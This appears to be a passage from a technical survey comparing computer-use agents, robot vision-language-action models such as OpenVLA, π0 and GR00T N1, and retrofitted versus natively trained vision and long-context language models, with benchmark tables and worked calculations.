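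An agent can score high on a computer-use test without using the screen well, because many tasks end with a changed file, and a program can often change the file directly. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) gives its agent a command line and a text editor on OSWorld-Verified to let it do this, and *SCALECUA* (2026) also provides a command line. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to services, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on code and 37% on the screen.

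How an agent gets the work done matters here because a text-only model with a command line might complete some of the same tasks, in which case the vision retrofit would deserve less of the credit. The gains that Zhou and colleagues report show that code helps a great deal, but not how many tasks an agent could finish without looking at the screen.

This objection applies less to the results for Holo3 and OpenCUA. Yutori lists both among agents that had neither an accessibility tree nor a separate way to run code. Such an agent can still open a terminal with the mouse and type commands, but it has to read the screen to do so.

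### Step limits and chance

Evaluations often give agents different step limits, which makes their scores hard to compare. OpenCUA-72B completed 39.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks with 15 steps, 44.9% with 50, and 45.0% with 100. Most tasks need fewer than 50 actions, and weaker agents waste extra steps by repeating themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more from the extra steps, scoring 42.9%, 58.1%, and 62.9% at the same limits. The backbone models barely benefited. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 4.4% with 15 steps to 5.0% with 100, so the step limit doesn't explain its low score.

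The step limit matters more on long tasks. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, limited to one action per step, gets a partial score of 20.3% with 150 steps and 49.1% with 500. GPT-5.5, which can take several actions per step, improves only from 46.7% to 49.5%. GPT-5.5 therefore appears more than twice as capable at 150 steps, but the two models score about the same at 500.

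Chance also affects the results. Wang and colleagues ran OpenCUA's Qwen2-VL version 16 times with random sampling turned off. It completed 20.1% of the tasks in a single run, but 38.6% at least once in 16 runs. Small differences, such as the date shown on the screen, could change the actions it took. Most entries on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard come from one run, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

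### Unfamiliar software

Wang and colleagues kept OSWorld's tasks out of their training data, but both include many of the same kinds of program. Models trained on Ubuntu recordings did better on OSWorld, while those trained on Windows and macOS recordings did better on a Windows test, though recordings from either source improved scores on both tests. On UI-Vision, a grounding test with a wide range of professional software, OpenCUA-72B found the right element only 37.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% on ScreenSpot-v2.

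The drop from OSWorld-Verified to OSWorld 2.0 fits the view that open agents do best on software and tasks close to their training. But the newer tasks are also about 48 times as long, which could also explain the drop. A fairer test would use short tasks in programs the agent had never seen. The closest to this is H Company's set of 486 business tasks, on which the company reports that Holo3 beats the Qwen3.5 models it is built on. However, H Company designed those tasks itself and trained Holo3 on similar imitation websites. It describes learning to use new, custom business software as its next step.

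Real computers add further difficulties, such as a user working on the same machine. Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-6 Astra through four tasks on a real Mac, using the same harness for both. Qwen3.8-Max completed fewer tasks and used 19.4 times as many reasoning tokens in the compared runs. Four tasks are too few for a firm ranking, but the two models differed far more in efficiency than one would expect from their benchmark scores.

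## Robot control models built on open language models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually build one by training an open vision-language model on recordings of the task, the same way they build screen-operating agents.

### How OpenVLA turns tokens into movement

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a seven-billion-parameter model from Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions, with Meta's Llama 2 7B as its language backbone. An earlier project, Prismatic, had connected Llama 2 to two vision encoders through a projector and trained the system on LLaVA-1.5's data. One encoder, SigLIP, is good at identifying things, and the other, DINOv2, keeps more detail about where they are.

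At each step the model receives one image and an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs seven numbers. Three move the robot's hand, three rotate it, and one controls the gripper. A language model can output only tokens, so the developers cut the range of each number into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a token. The range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, because a few extreme movements would otherwise make the bins too wide. Llama 2's tokenizer had only 100 spare tokens, so the developers overwrote the 256 least-used tokens.

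Suppose the range is scaled to run from −1 to 1 and the right movement is 0.31. With the bins numbered from 0 to 255:

(0.31 + 1) / 2 × 256 = 167.68, which falls in bin 167

Bin 167 covers values from about 0.305 to 0.313. If the software converts the token back to the middle of the bin, the robot moves by 0.309, so the rounding error is small.

Training worked as it did for LLaVA, with action tokens in place of the written answer. The developers used 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than 70 robot datasets. They made 27 passes through the data, whereas language models are usually trained with one or two. Training took 21,500 A100-hours, about 190 times as many as LLaVA required.

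### OpenVLA's results, speed and cost

The developers compared OpenVLA with RT-2-X, a closed Google model with 55 billion parameters, and with Octo, a small open model that is not built on a vision-language model. The scores are percentages, and partial success earned half credit on some tasks.

| Robot | Tasks | Trials per model | OpenVLA | RT-2-X | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm | 17 | 170 | 70.6 | 50.6 | 20.0 |
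| Google's mobile robot | 12 | 60 | 85.0 | 78.3 | 26.7 |

On Google's robot, OpenVLA led RT-2-X by only four trials out of 60, which could be due to chance. Its lead on the WidowX arm is more convincing, but the model's design may not explain all of it. OpenVLA trained on nearly three times as many demonstrations as RT-2-X, and its developers cleaned the data more carefully.

OpenVLA produces about six actions per second on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and needs 15GB of memory. Its speed affects how often it completes tasks. On a slower card, one compressed version ran at only 1.2 actions per second and completed 58.1% of a set of eight tasks, compared with 71.3% for the uncompressed model. A more heavily compressed version ran at three actions per second and completed 71.9%. The two compressed versions predicted recorded actions about equally well, so the developers attribute the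 first version's lower completion rate to its slower speed.

To adapt OpenVLA to a new robot arm, the developers collected between 10 and 150 demonstrations of each task. Full fine-tuning took 5 to 15 hours on eight A100s. A LoRA adapter took 10 to 15 hours on one A100 and did about as well, succeeding in 68.2% of 33 trials, compared with 69.7% for full fine-tuning. Freezing the vision encoder lowered success to 47.0%. Image features good enough for describing a scene apparently lack some of the spatial detail needed to control an arm.

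Robot actions can also be written as ordinary text. In *LLaRA*, Li, Mata and colleagues (2024) trained a LLaVA-style model to write the image coordinates where the robot should act, along with any rotation in degrees. Separate software converts the coordinates into positions in the room, which requires a calibrated camera. Writing image coordinates is close to what the model already does when it locates an object in a picture, and Li and colleagues needed only about 8,000 simulated demonstrations and a thousand images from the real setting.

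### Continuous action generators

OpenVLA is slow because it needs seven tokens for each action, and each token requires a separate pass through the language model. To control a robot at 50 actions per second, it would need to generate 350 tokens per second. Newer models mostly use a separate, smaller network that outputs many actions at once as decimal numbers.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, took this approach at the company Physical Intelligence. They started from PaliGemma, Google's open vision-language model with three billion parameters, and added an "action expert" with 300 million. The action expert produces a chunk of 50 future actions by a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε:

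A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The action expert sees the mixture and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration, A − ε. To generate a movement, it starts from new noise and takes ten steps:

A^(τ + 0.1) = A^τ + 0.1 × predicted direction

If one number in the noise is −0.50 and the right value is 0.31, the ideal direction is 0.81, and each of the ten steps adds 0.081. In practice, the predicted direction changes a little from step to step. Starting from noise also lets the model produce different good movements. If half the demonstrations pass a cup on the left and half on the right, a model trained to give the average would drive the arm into the cup.

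This is faster because the large backbone processes each observation only once. The software stores its keys and values, so only the action expert runs ten times. The movement is smoother because the model generates neighbouring actions together. Not using bins probably matters less, since OpenVLA's rounding errors are small.

Nvidia's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a similar model for humanoid robots. Its vision-language model, Eagle-2, builds on the small open language model SmolLM2. The action network takes its features from the language model's twelfth layer, because the developers found that using a middle layer instead of the last one made control faster and more successful.

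| Model | Language backbone | Total parameters | Actions produced together | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 | 6 actions per second |
| π0 | Gemma, in PaliGemma | 3.3 billion | 50 | Up to 50 actions per second |
| GR00T N1 | SmolLM2, in Eagle-2 | 2.2 billion | 16 | 16 actions in 0.064 seconds |

The hardware differed, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. Black and colleagues also trained OpenVLA on their own data and compared it with π0 on five tasks, including folding shirts and bagging groceries. π0 did much better, even in a version trained for no more steps than OpenVLA. They say OpenVLA did poorly because it cannot produce chunks.

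One drawback of chunks is that the robot keeps acting on an old image until it finishes the chunk or plans again. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a version of π0's successor, π0.5, that plans again after five actions. This version starts from the robot's previous ten actions instead of random noise and needs only one step to produce the next ten.

### Newer models and real robots

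The strongest open robot model is hard to identify because developers tend to test models on their own robots and tasks. π0.5, which outsiders can download and fine-tune, came first among fourteen models in a 2026 comparison on simulated tasks. LingBot-VLA 2.0, which the Chinese company Robbyant released in July 2026, is another strong candidate. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation to Application*, trained it on 50,000 hours of recordings from 20 types of robot and 10,000 hours of video filmed by people as they worked with their hands. The earlier π0 used about 10,000 hours of robot data. LingBot can control a robot's head, waist, wheels and fingers as well as its arms.

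Results on real robots come from small tests. After fine-tuning, π0 averaged more than half the available points over ten trials on each of a set of long tasks, such as folding laundry from a crumpled pile, assembling a cardboard box and packing eggs. Controlling a humanoid, GR00T N1 scored 11.5 out of 15 at passing an object from one hand to the other and shelving it, and 11 out of 15 (73%) at putting unfamiliar objects into an unfamiliar container. With 15 trials, a 73% success rate is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 92%. Wu and colleagues tested LingBot on nine two-armed tasks and two longer ones with mobile robots, and report that their changes improved its performance.

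### What the language backbone contributes

Black and colleagues also trained a 470-million-parameter model that was not built on a pretrained vision-language model. It followed instructions much less accurately than π0, and step-by-step commands from a human expert did not improve its overall results. But it is only a seventh of π0's size, which they acknowledge makes the comparison unfair. The small model still beat OpenVLA on the five tasks above, so a robot evidently does not need a large language backbone to be dexterous.

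*OpenVLA*'s experiments also suggest that pretraining on images and text mainly helps a robot choose the right object. The developers tried different vision-language models as the starting point. LLaVA and the older IDEFICS-1 did about equally well with one object on the table, but with several objects, LLaVA's success rate was 35 percentage points higher. On narrow tasks with a single instruction, Diffusion Policy, which learns each task from scratch without a language model, matched or beat OpenVLA.

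OpenVLA is better at telling familiar things apart than at handling new ones. In one set of trials, the developers kept the scene the same and changed only the object named in the instruction. OpenVLA scored 27 out of 30, so it was clearly using the words. On four tasks with objects or instructions absent from the relevant training data, it scored 14.5 out of 40, and RT-2-X scored 15.5. OpenVLA's developers think RT-2-X kept more of its general knowledge because it continued to train on web data alongside its robot data, but a one-point difference is very weak evidence for this.

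The concern is still reasonable, since much shorter training on images caused large losses of text ability in other models. Developers now try several ways to protect the backbone. Nvidia freezes the language part of GR00T N1 and trains the rest. According to *π0.5* (2025), that model's action expert can read the backbone's features, but the backbone can't read the action expert's. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a stronger separation in the next model, which uses Gemma 3 4B. The training software stops the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone, which they could disrupt. The backbone learns instead from web data and actions written as tokens.

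### How small changes break the models

Many models score above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a named item in a basket. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes these tasks in seven ways, including moving the camera, starting the arm in a different position, rewording the instruction, and adding or moving objects. The benchmark has 10,030 variants, according to *DIVA* (2026), and models train only on the original tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

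| Model | Original tasks | Camera moved | Arm's starting position | New wording | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA with a second camera on the robot's wrist. Without that camera, it scored only 16.8% when the main camera was moved. Most models performed better with extra objects than with a target in a new place, which suggests they had partly memorised where to reach.

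Rewording the instruction lowered success less than moving the camera, and Fei and colleagues found that this was because the models often ignored the instruction. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as before on one group of tasks, though much worse on long tasks. When the instruction named a different target in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the models often still picked up the original object. If a scene always comes with the same task in training, a model can learn to ignore the instruction.

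OpenVLA's score fell 50 points when instructions were reworded, and it passed the test with paired instructions on a real robot. Fei and colleagues' conclusion that these models tend to ignore language completely is therefore too strong as a general claim. Narrow training data probably explains much of the problem, and some designs handle new wording well. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model in which a separate planner interprets the instruction. Rewording did not lower its score of 88.6%, but it scored 9.8% when the camera moved.

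Newer models handle these changes better, but their scores still drop considerably. The same paper reports that π0.5 scores 84.6% across all the changes, compared with about 97% on the original tasks. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 69.7% with a moved camera for a model that describes movements relative to what it sees instead of in fixed room coordinates. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the success rate of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 fell from 63% to 46% and then 29% as the camera moved further. Paraphrasing the instructions made almost no difference, but adding more typing errors lowered the model's score from 61% to 42.5%.

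### The distance from the released text model

Llama 2 could not take in camera images or move anything when Meta released it, so no test of the released model could have measured how well or how safely it would control a robot. OpenVLA keeps Llama 2's architecture but changes its weights and the meaning of 256 tokens. Unlike a text model's wrong answers, OpenVLA's errors take effect without anyone acting on them, because its output directly moves a robot arm about six times a second.

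Much of the new ability comes from robot data, and collecting it is a major limit on outsiders. Someone usually has to operate a robot by hand for every demonstration. Nvidia had 88 hours of such recordings from its own humanoids and used video-generation models to produce another 827 hours. It also generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours in simulation. Training GR00T N1 then took about 50,000 hours on H100 GPUs. Fine-tuning a finished robot model takes much less computing, but the result may work only with the camera position and objects in the new demonstrations. Reliability is also a problem for unsupervised work. *OpenVLA* reports that its model usually succeeds less than 90% of the time on the tasks tested.

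Robot control models must run fast, which keeps their backbones small, so a much larger text model could not easily replace those backbones. The larger model could still plan the work. Black and colleagues had a separate vision-language model break jobs such as clearing a table into short commands for π0. This improved the results, though less than commands from a human expert did.

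## Retrofitted models compared with natively trained ones

A model's published scores depend on its language backbone, training data and computing power, as well as on whether it gained an ability during or after pretraining. The scores alone therefore can't show how much a model loses by gaining the ability later. A fair comparison holds as many of the other factors constant as possible.

### Two vision models on one backbone

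*Training a Qwen 3-8B Vision Bridge*, an undated post by ryan-goodfire, compares a small vision retrofit of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-VL-8B, Alibaba's own vision-language model on the same backbone. The post is on a sharing site run by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. It deserves less weight than a published paper because it gives only a username and has not been peer reviewed. Still, the method looks careful. Every model answered the same questions in the same testing program, which reproduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's published scores to within 1.6 points.

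The table gives differences in percentage points.

| Test | Retrofit against LLaVA-1.5-7B | Retrofit against Qwen3-VL-8B | Retrofit with the image against without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | +15.4 | −20.0 | +54.5 |
| GQA (objects and how they relate) | +4.3 | +3.3 | +26.9 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | +2.2 | −0.8 | +41.8 |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | +9.9 | −4.1 | +1.6 |

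The retrofit did about as well as Alibaba's model at recognising objects and the relations between them, but far worse at reading text.

The small gap on MMMU may be misleading. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 48.7% in ryan-goodfire's test, while InternVL3.5-8B, which also builds on Qwen3-8B, scored 73.4% when Wang and colleagues tested it. InternVL3.5 learned to reason at length before answering, and the models in ryan-goodfire's test may not have done so. If that explains the difference, his test understates how much heavy training can improve performance on hard questions.

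Strictly speaking, Qwen3-VL-8B is also a retrofitted model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, lists Qwen3-VL among the models that join a finished vision encoder to a finished language model. The comparison is therefore between a light retrofit by an outsider and a much heavier one by the backbone's own developer.

### The blind test and MMMU-Pro

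The last column of the table comes from a blind test, in which the same model answers the same questions without the images. The retrofit scored 44.6% on MMMU with the images and 43.0% without them, so its 9.9-point lead over LLaVA-1.5 comes mostly from a better language model, as ryan-goodfire acknowledges.

A model can answer such questions without the image for several reasons. Guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. General knowledge can rule out some options, and a question about an electrical circuit may state every value in its text and use the diagram only as an illustration. A small gain from the image may therefore reflect a test that requires little vision rather than a model that processes images poorly. The same retrofitted model gained 54.5 points from the image on TextVQA.

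The scoring method can distort a blind test too. Half the correct answers on POPE are "yes". A blind model that always answers "no" gets 50% accuracy but an F1 score near zero, because F1 rewards only correct "yes" answers. Using F1 would make the image appear to add far more than it does, so ryan-goodfire used accuracy.

MMMU-Pro (2024) revises the MMMU benchmark to make it harder for models to succeed without looking at the images. It removes questions that text-only models could answer, raises the number of options from four to as many as ten, and adds a version in which the question appears only inside the image.

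Scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable, partly because extra options reduce lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest. With n options, it scores

k + (1 − k)/n

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.3% on MMMU and 78.5% on MMMU-Pro. If every MMMU question had four options and the model guessed at random when it couldn't work out the answer, a score of 84.3% would mean it could answer 79.1% of the questions without guessing. With ten options per question, it would then score 81.2%. Fewer lucky guesses would therefore explain about 3 of the 5.8 points lost, and harder questions would have to explain the rest. The largest Qwen3-VL model's score fell further, from 80.6% to 69.3%.

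### Why retrofits read small text badly

In a follow-up post, *Same pixels, different token budget*, ryan-goodfire looked for the cause of the 20-point deficit on TextVQA. Two new versions of the retrofit cut each image into the same tiles and ran them through the same frozen encoders. The first passed every token to the language model and gained 7.1 points. The second merged each group of four tokens into one and gained 1.1 points, which could be chance. With all the tokens, scores on the other three tests moved by less than a point, so the extra detail helped specifically with reading.

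Compression may not always destroy small text, but it may need more training than a small retrofit gets. The compressed version's projector had trained badly, and 97% of the variation in its output lay along a single direction, leaving little to distinguish one part of an image from another. InternVL3.5 also merges every four tokens into one, reducing each tile from 1,024 tokens to 256. Its Flash version reduces some tiles to 64 tokens, and Wang and colleagues report that this halves the total number of tokens with almost no loss of performance.

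Passing on all the tokens closed 36% of the gap, leaving about 12.8 points. ryan-goodfire attributes the remainder to Alibaba's much larger training set but did not test this. Qwen3-VL also accepts images at their original resolution, which could account for some of the difference.

Results from Yu and colleagues agree with Cocchi and colleagues' finding that a stronger language model does little to improve reading. Yu's group retrofitted two sizes of Qwen3 with the same 1.6 million examples and listed the scores of Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2-VL-2B for comparison.

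| Model | MMMU | MathVista (mathematics with images) | OCRBench (reading text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofit of Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 49.6 | 69.1 |
| Retrofit of Qwen3-32B | 56.9 | 61.8 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 41.1 | 43.0 | 80.9 |

Making the backbone eight times larger raised the mathematics score by 12.2 points but the reading score by only 4.7. The official model with 2 billion parameters read text better than the retrofit with 32 billion, but did much worse on questions that needed knowledge and reasoning. The models had different training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the reading gap comes from data and how much from the way the models process images.

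### Degrees of native training

Developers often call a model native even though it began as a finished text model. One example is the InternVL3 family (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (2025) describes InternVL3's training as native because the model learned from text, images, video and screenshots together, and contrasts it with models adapted from text-only ones. But it also reports that InternVL3's language models came from Qwen2.5 or InternLM3. Three-quarters of the training tokens were multimodal, a ratio that reportedly gave the best performance.

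Wang and colleagues likewise call the first training stage of InternVL3.5 "native pre-training". That stage starts from released Qwen3 and gpt-oss models, so the version built on gpt-oss-20b counts as native by their definition, even though it is a retrofit from OpenAI's point of view.

Kimi K2.5 has a stronger claim to being natively trained, because Moonshot took a nearly finished version of its text model Kimi K2 and trained it on another 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Before that, however, the company trained the vision encoder separately on about a trillion tokens and then briefly trained only the projector, much as LLaVA's developers did.

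| Model | Text training before images | Training on text and images together |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | A finished chat model | About 1.2 million examples |
| InternVL3 | An existing language model | 200 billion tokens |
| InternVL3.5 | A finished language model | About 250 billion tokens |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 15 trillion tokens | About 15 trillion tokens |
| Largest models in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* | None | 2 trillion tokens |

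A heavily trained retrofit and a native model can have the same structure and even the same starting point. They differ mainly in how much joint training they received and how early it began.

### When to introduce images

Moonshot tested whether it matters when images are added to training, keeping the total amounts of text and image data fixed, with images making up a tenth of the total. Images were introduced at the start, halfway through training, or 80% of the way through, and made up 10%, 20% or 50% of the data from that point on, respectively.

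| Images introduced | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| After 50% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| After 80% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

Introducing images late lowered visual reasoning scores by 4.8 points and reading scores by 4.2, and it did not improve text scores. These losses are much smaller than the 20-point gap between the two Qwen3-8B models on TextVQA. Even the schedule that introduced images latest devoted a tenth of pretraining to them, far more than a small retrofit does. The amount and quality of visual training probably matter more than its timing.

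*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found a similar penalty at a larger scale. It compared late fusion with joint training from the start, using mixture-of-experts models of 13.5 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens. Late fusion averaged 40.7 on visual questions, compared with 43.1 for joint training, and 51.8 on text tests, compared with 54.3.

The penalty was 3.7 points on general visual questions, 1.8 on tests of counting and spatial understanding, and only 1.0 on reading text and charts. The last figure doesn't show that late fusion is harmless for reading, because fine print was probably illegible to all the models. The study's default encoder shrinks images to 224 pixels square, and even the best model scored only 27.2 on the reading tests. The models also learned to generate images, which most retrofits don't do, and this could have changed how the two abilities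 interacted.

The same paper includes a finer series of tests on models with 2.3 billion parameters. Each model trained on one trillion tokens in total, but the amount of text it saw before images were added varied. Visual scores fell steadily as this text-only phase grew longer. But half of the data after that phase was visual, so a model that started with images saw 500 billion visual tokens, while one that started with 800 billion tokens of text saw only 100 billion. The decline could come from the smaller amount of visual data as much as from the delay.

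A further experiment trained every model on the same 200 billion tokens of mixed data, after text-only phases of different lengths. The longer the text-only phase, the less active the layers that process images became, and the less the text tokens attended to the image. The authors call this "vision laziness" and suggest that a strong language model learns to rely on its existing knowledge. That would fit the blind test, where Qwen3-8B answered many MMMU questions without the picture. However, the experiment measured activity inside the models, which is only indirect evidence of how accurate their answers are.

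#### A trade-off between captions and text

In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) found that, with a fixed budget of 56 billion tokens, introducing images late in training made models better at predicting captions. It did not make them consistently better at answering questions about images, and it made them worse at text.

In their formula, the harm to a model's text predictions depends on R, the share of image-caption data in the later training. As a fraction of the greatest possible harm, it grows towards

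kR / (kR + 1 − R)

For text, the estimated value of k is 0.105. The formula then gives a harm of 0.04 for a mixture with 30% captions, 0.095 for 50% and 0.27 for 78%, so the harm nearly triples between 50% and 78%. This supports the practice of keeping plenty of ordinary text in the training data. The formula holds only up to about 82% captions. A billion-parameter model trained on captions alone in the second phase scored 31.4% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, compared with 48.6% for the model trained with images from the start.

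The advantage in caption prediction shrank by 40% between the 300-million and the billion-parameter models, while the harm to text hardly changed. Liew and colleagues conclude that early introduction is better for larger models. But the largest models in their timing experiment were hundreds of times smaller than GLM 5.2, so extending the trend to that size is speculative.

### The value of a finished text model

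Researchers use "late fusion" in two senses, which can make their results seem to conflict. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any design with a separate vision encoder, even when all the parts are trained together from the start. In the paper's early-fusion models, image patches go directly into the language model without an encoder.

Across 457 trained models, mostly of 0.3 to 4 billion parameters, the two designs performed about equally well for the same computing power C. In both cases, the prediction loss L followed

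L ∝ C^(−0.049)

so doubling the computing power lowered the loss by about 3.3%. After training on 300 billion tokens and then on LLaVA's instruction data, models without an encoder averaged 47.6 on visual tests and those with one averaged 46.8. On TextVQA, the scores were 28.1 and 25.8. A separate encoder therefore seems to be at most a small handicap, and it can't explain why retrofits do so much worse than official models at reading text.

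Shukor and colleagues also compared training from scratch with starting from DCLM-1B, a text model already trained on more than two trillion tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens. It could need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and on documents that mix text with images.

They see this as a point in favour of native training, because a developer who starts from nothing must also pay for the text model. For an outsider who downloads a finished model, the same result favours the retrofit, because the released weights can save up to a trillion tokens of training. A retrofit can therefore be by far the cheapest option for the person doing it, even when it is a worse use of the total computing power.

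### Light and heavy training for long context

Developers usually add long context late in training, even to models they call native. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 15 trillion mixed tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens, then used YaRN to extend the window in steps from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens. OpenAI had already used YaRN to extend gpt-oss. An outsider may therefore extend a model with the same formula as its developer, and the main difference is how much each trains the model afterwards.

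The amount of training used to extend a model's context can vary greatly. *Kimi K2.5* lists 500 billion tokens at the start of its context extension and 200 billion at the end, about 700 billion in total. Peng and colleagues' YaRN extension of Llama 2 7B to 65,536 tokens used about 1.7 billion, roughly 1/400 as many. Moonshot's data also included long videos and long examples of reasoning, which teach a model to use distant information as well as handle distant positions.

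Outside developers can do well with an intermediate amount of training. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, which criticised minimal extensions, describes ProLong, a version of Llama 3 8B given long-context training on 40 billion tokens. It reports that ProLong beat Meta's own long-context successor, Llama 3.1 8B, on most long-document tasks after about 5% as much long-context training. A retrofit can therefore match an official model if it includes enough suitable training, although ProLong still used more than twenty times as many tokens as the YaRN extension.

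Lightly extended models have trouble combining information from many places, and even heavily trained models still have this trouble. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5 correctly answered 61.0% of the questions in LongBench v2, a test of understanding and reasoning over long texts. The closed models Moonshot tested scored between 54.5% (GPT-5.2) and 68.2% (Gemini 3 Pro).

Some of the remaining difficulty may have little to do with the context window. Reinforcement learning on image tasks raised Kimi K2.5's LongBench v2 score from 56.7% to 58.9% during its development. Moonshot suggests that training the model to extract information from images also helped it with text. An outsider might therefore improve an extended model by training its reasoning, without changing its position encoding again.

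### Whether the gap is closing

Small vision retrofits have improved a great deal since 2023, but so have official models. In ryan-goodfire's tests, Qwen3-VL-8B beat LLaVA-1.5 by about 35 points on TextVQA. The first Qwen3-8B retrofit achieved 44% of that gain over LLaVA-1.5, and the version that passed along all its image tokens achieved 64%.

The gap is probably larger among the most capable models. Baseten attached a projector to the frozen GLM 5.2 and scored 55% on MMMU-Pro, more than 23 points below Kimi K2.5, even though Baseten took its encoder from the next Kimi model. The language models and later training also differ, so the gap can't all be attributed to adding vision late. A same-backbone test at that scale would require joint training of GLM 5.2 on trillions of tokens, which few organisations other than its developer could afford.

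## Official multimodal and long-context versions that followed

Several developers have released official versions of their models with abilities that outsiders had already added, usually within five months of the first outside version. OpenAI is the exception, as by early November 2026 it had apparently not released an open-weight model that accepts images, about 14 months after the Shanghai AI Laboratory added vision to gpt-oss-20b.

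### The longer window of Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a context window of 8K tokens. That same month, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024) described an 80K version of the smaller model in *Extending Llama-3's Context Ten-Fold Overnight*. Training took eight hours on one machine with eight GPUs. They used QLoRA, which trains LoRA adapters while the frozen weights stay compressed, and credited most of the gain to only 3,500 examples written by GPT-4.

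In July, *ChatQA 2* (2024) extended both sizes to 128K with 8 billion tokens of training. It raised the RoPE base from 500,000 to 150 million. The NTK-aware formula would have given only 8.4 million for a window 16 times as long, which leaves many of the slow pairs turning too fast. With a base of 150 million, every pair that completed less than one turn within the original window turns at least 22 times more slowly, so none reaches an unfamiliar angle. *ChatQA 2* also replaced Llama 3's own markers for the start and end of a document with different characters, because the original markers seemed to make the model ignore earlier text.

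Meta released Llama 3.1 later that month, also with a 128K window. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the new 405-billion-parameter model reached that length in six stages, over about 800 billion tokens, a hundred times as many as *ChatQA 2* used. Meta trained at each length until the model's scores on short texts had fully recovered and it could find every hidden fact in needle tests. It left long texts until last to save computing. In the instruction training that followed, only 0.11% of the examples were long-context, but they averaged 38,000 tokens each and so made up about 5% of the text.

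Needle tests are an easy standard, which may help explain why Llama 3.1 70B did much worse on RULER at 128K than at 32K. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) found that most developers extend context in fewer stages than Meta. DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.5 and several others extended it to 32K and then to 128K. Developers generally kept 70% to 75% of the data short to protect performance on ordinary texts.

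### Meta's vision adapter

Meta was working on vision at the same time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes experiments with image input on all three sizes of Llama 3.1, and in September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2 Vision with the same kind of adapter. The adapter follows Flamingo's design and adds a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, these added layers have about 100 billion parameters, roughly 2,000 times as many as Baseten's projector for GLM 5.2.

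Meta built the system in three steps:

1. It trained an image encoder on 2.5 billion image-text pairs.
2. It trained the encoder and the cross-attention layers together on about six billion pairs, and then on about 500 million better ones at higher resolution.
3. It replaced the base language model with the instruction-tuned one and trained the encoder and adapter on conversations about images.

The language model's weights stayed frozen in the second and third steps, so adding vision could not change how it handled text-only requests. The design also saves computation because the language model's own layers process only the text. In Meta's data, an average image took up 2,308 tokens and its text 192.

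Meta's 8-billion-parameter version scored 78.2 on TextVQA and 49.6 on MMMU. Cocchi and colleagues applied the LLaVA-1.5 recipe to Llama 3.1 8B and got 58.4 and 39.4. Meta's model reasoned step by step on MMMU, which may account for some of the MMMU difference. The gap of about 20 points in reading text is close to the gap between ryan-goodfire's retrofit and Qwen3-VL-8B.

Meta's paper suggests some causes. Reading improved greatly when Meta added text extracted from the images to the training captions, and when it trained the encoder, which LLaVA's developers and Baseten left frozen. Meta also allowed images up to four times as large as LLaVA-1.5's for most of the training, and larger ones at the end.

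These results also weaken *IAA*'s case against cross-attention. The largest version beat GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, on all six tests in Meta's comparison. Cross-attention can evidently work well, at least when a developer has billions of image-text pairs for training.

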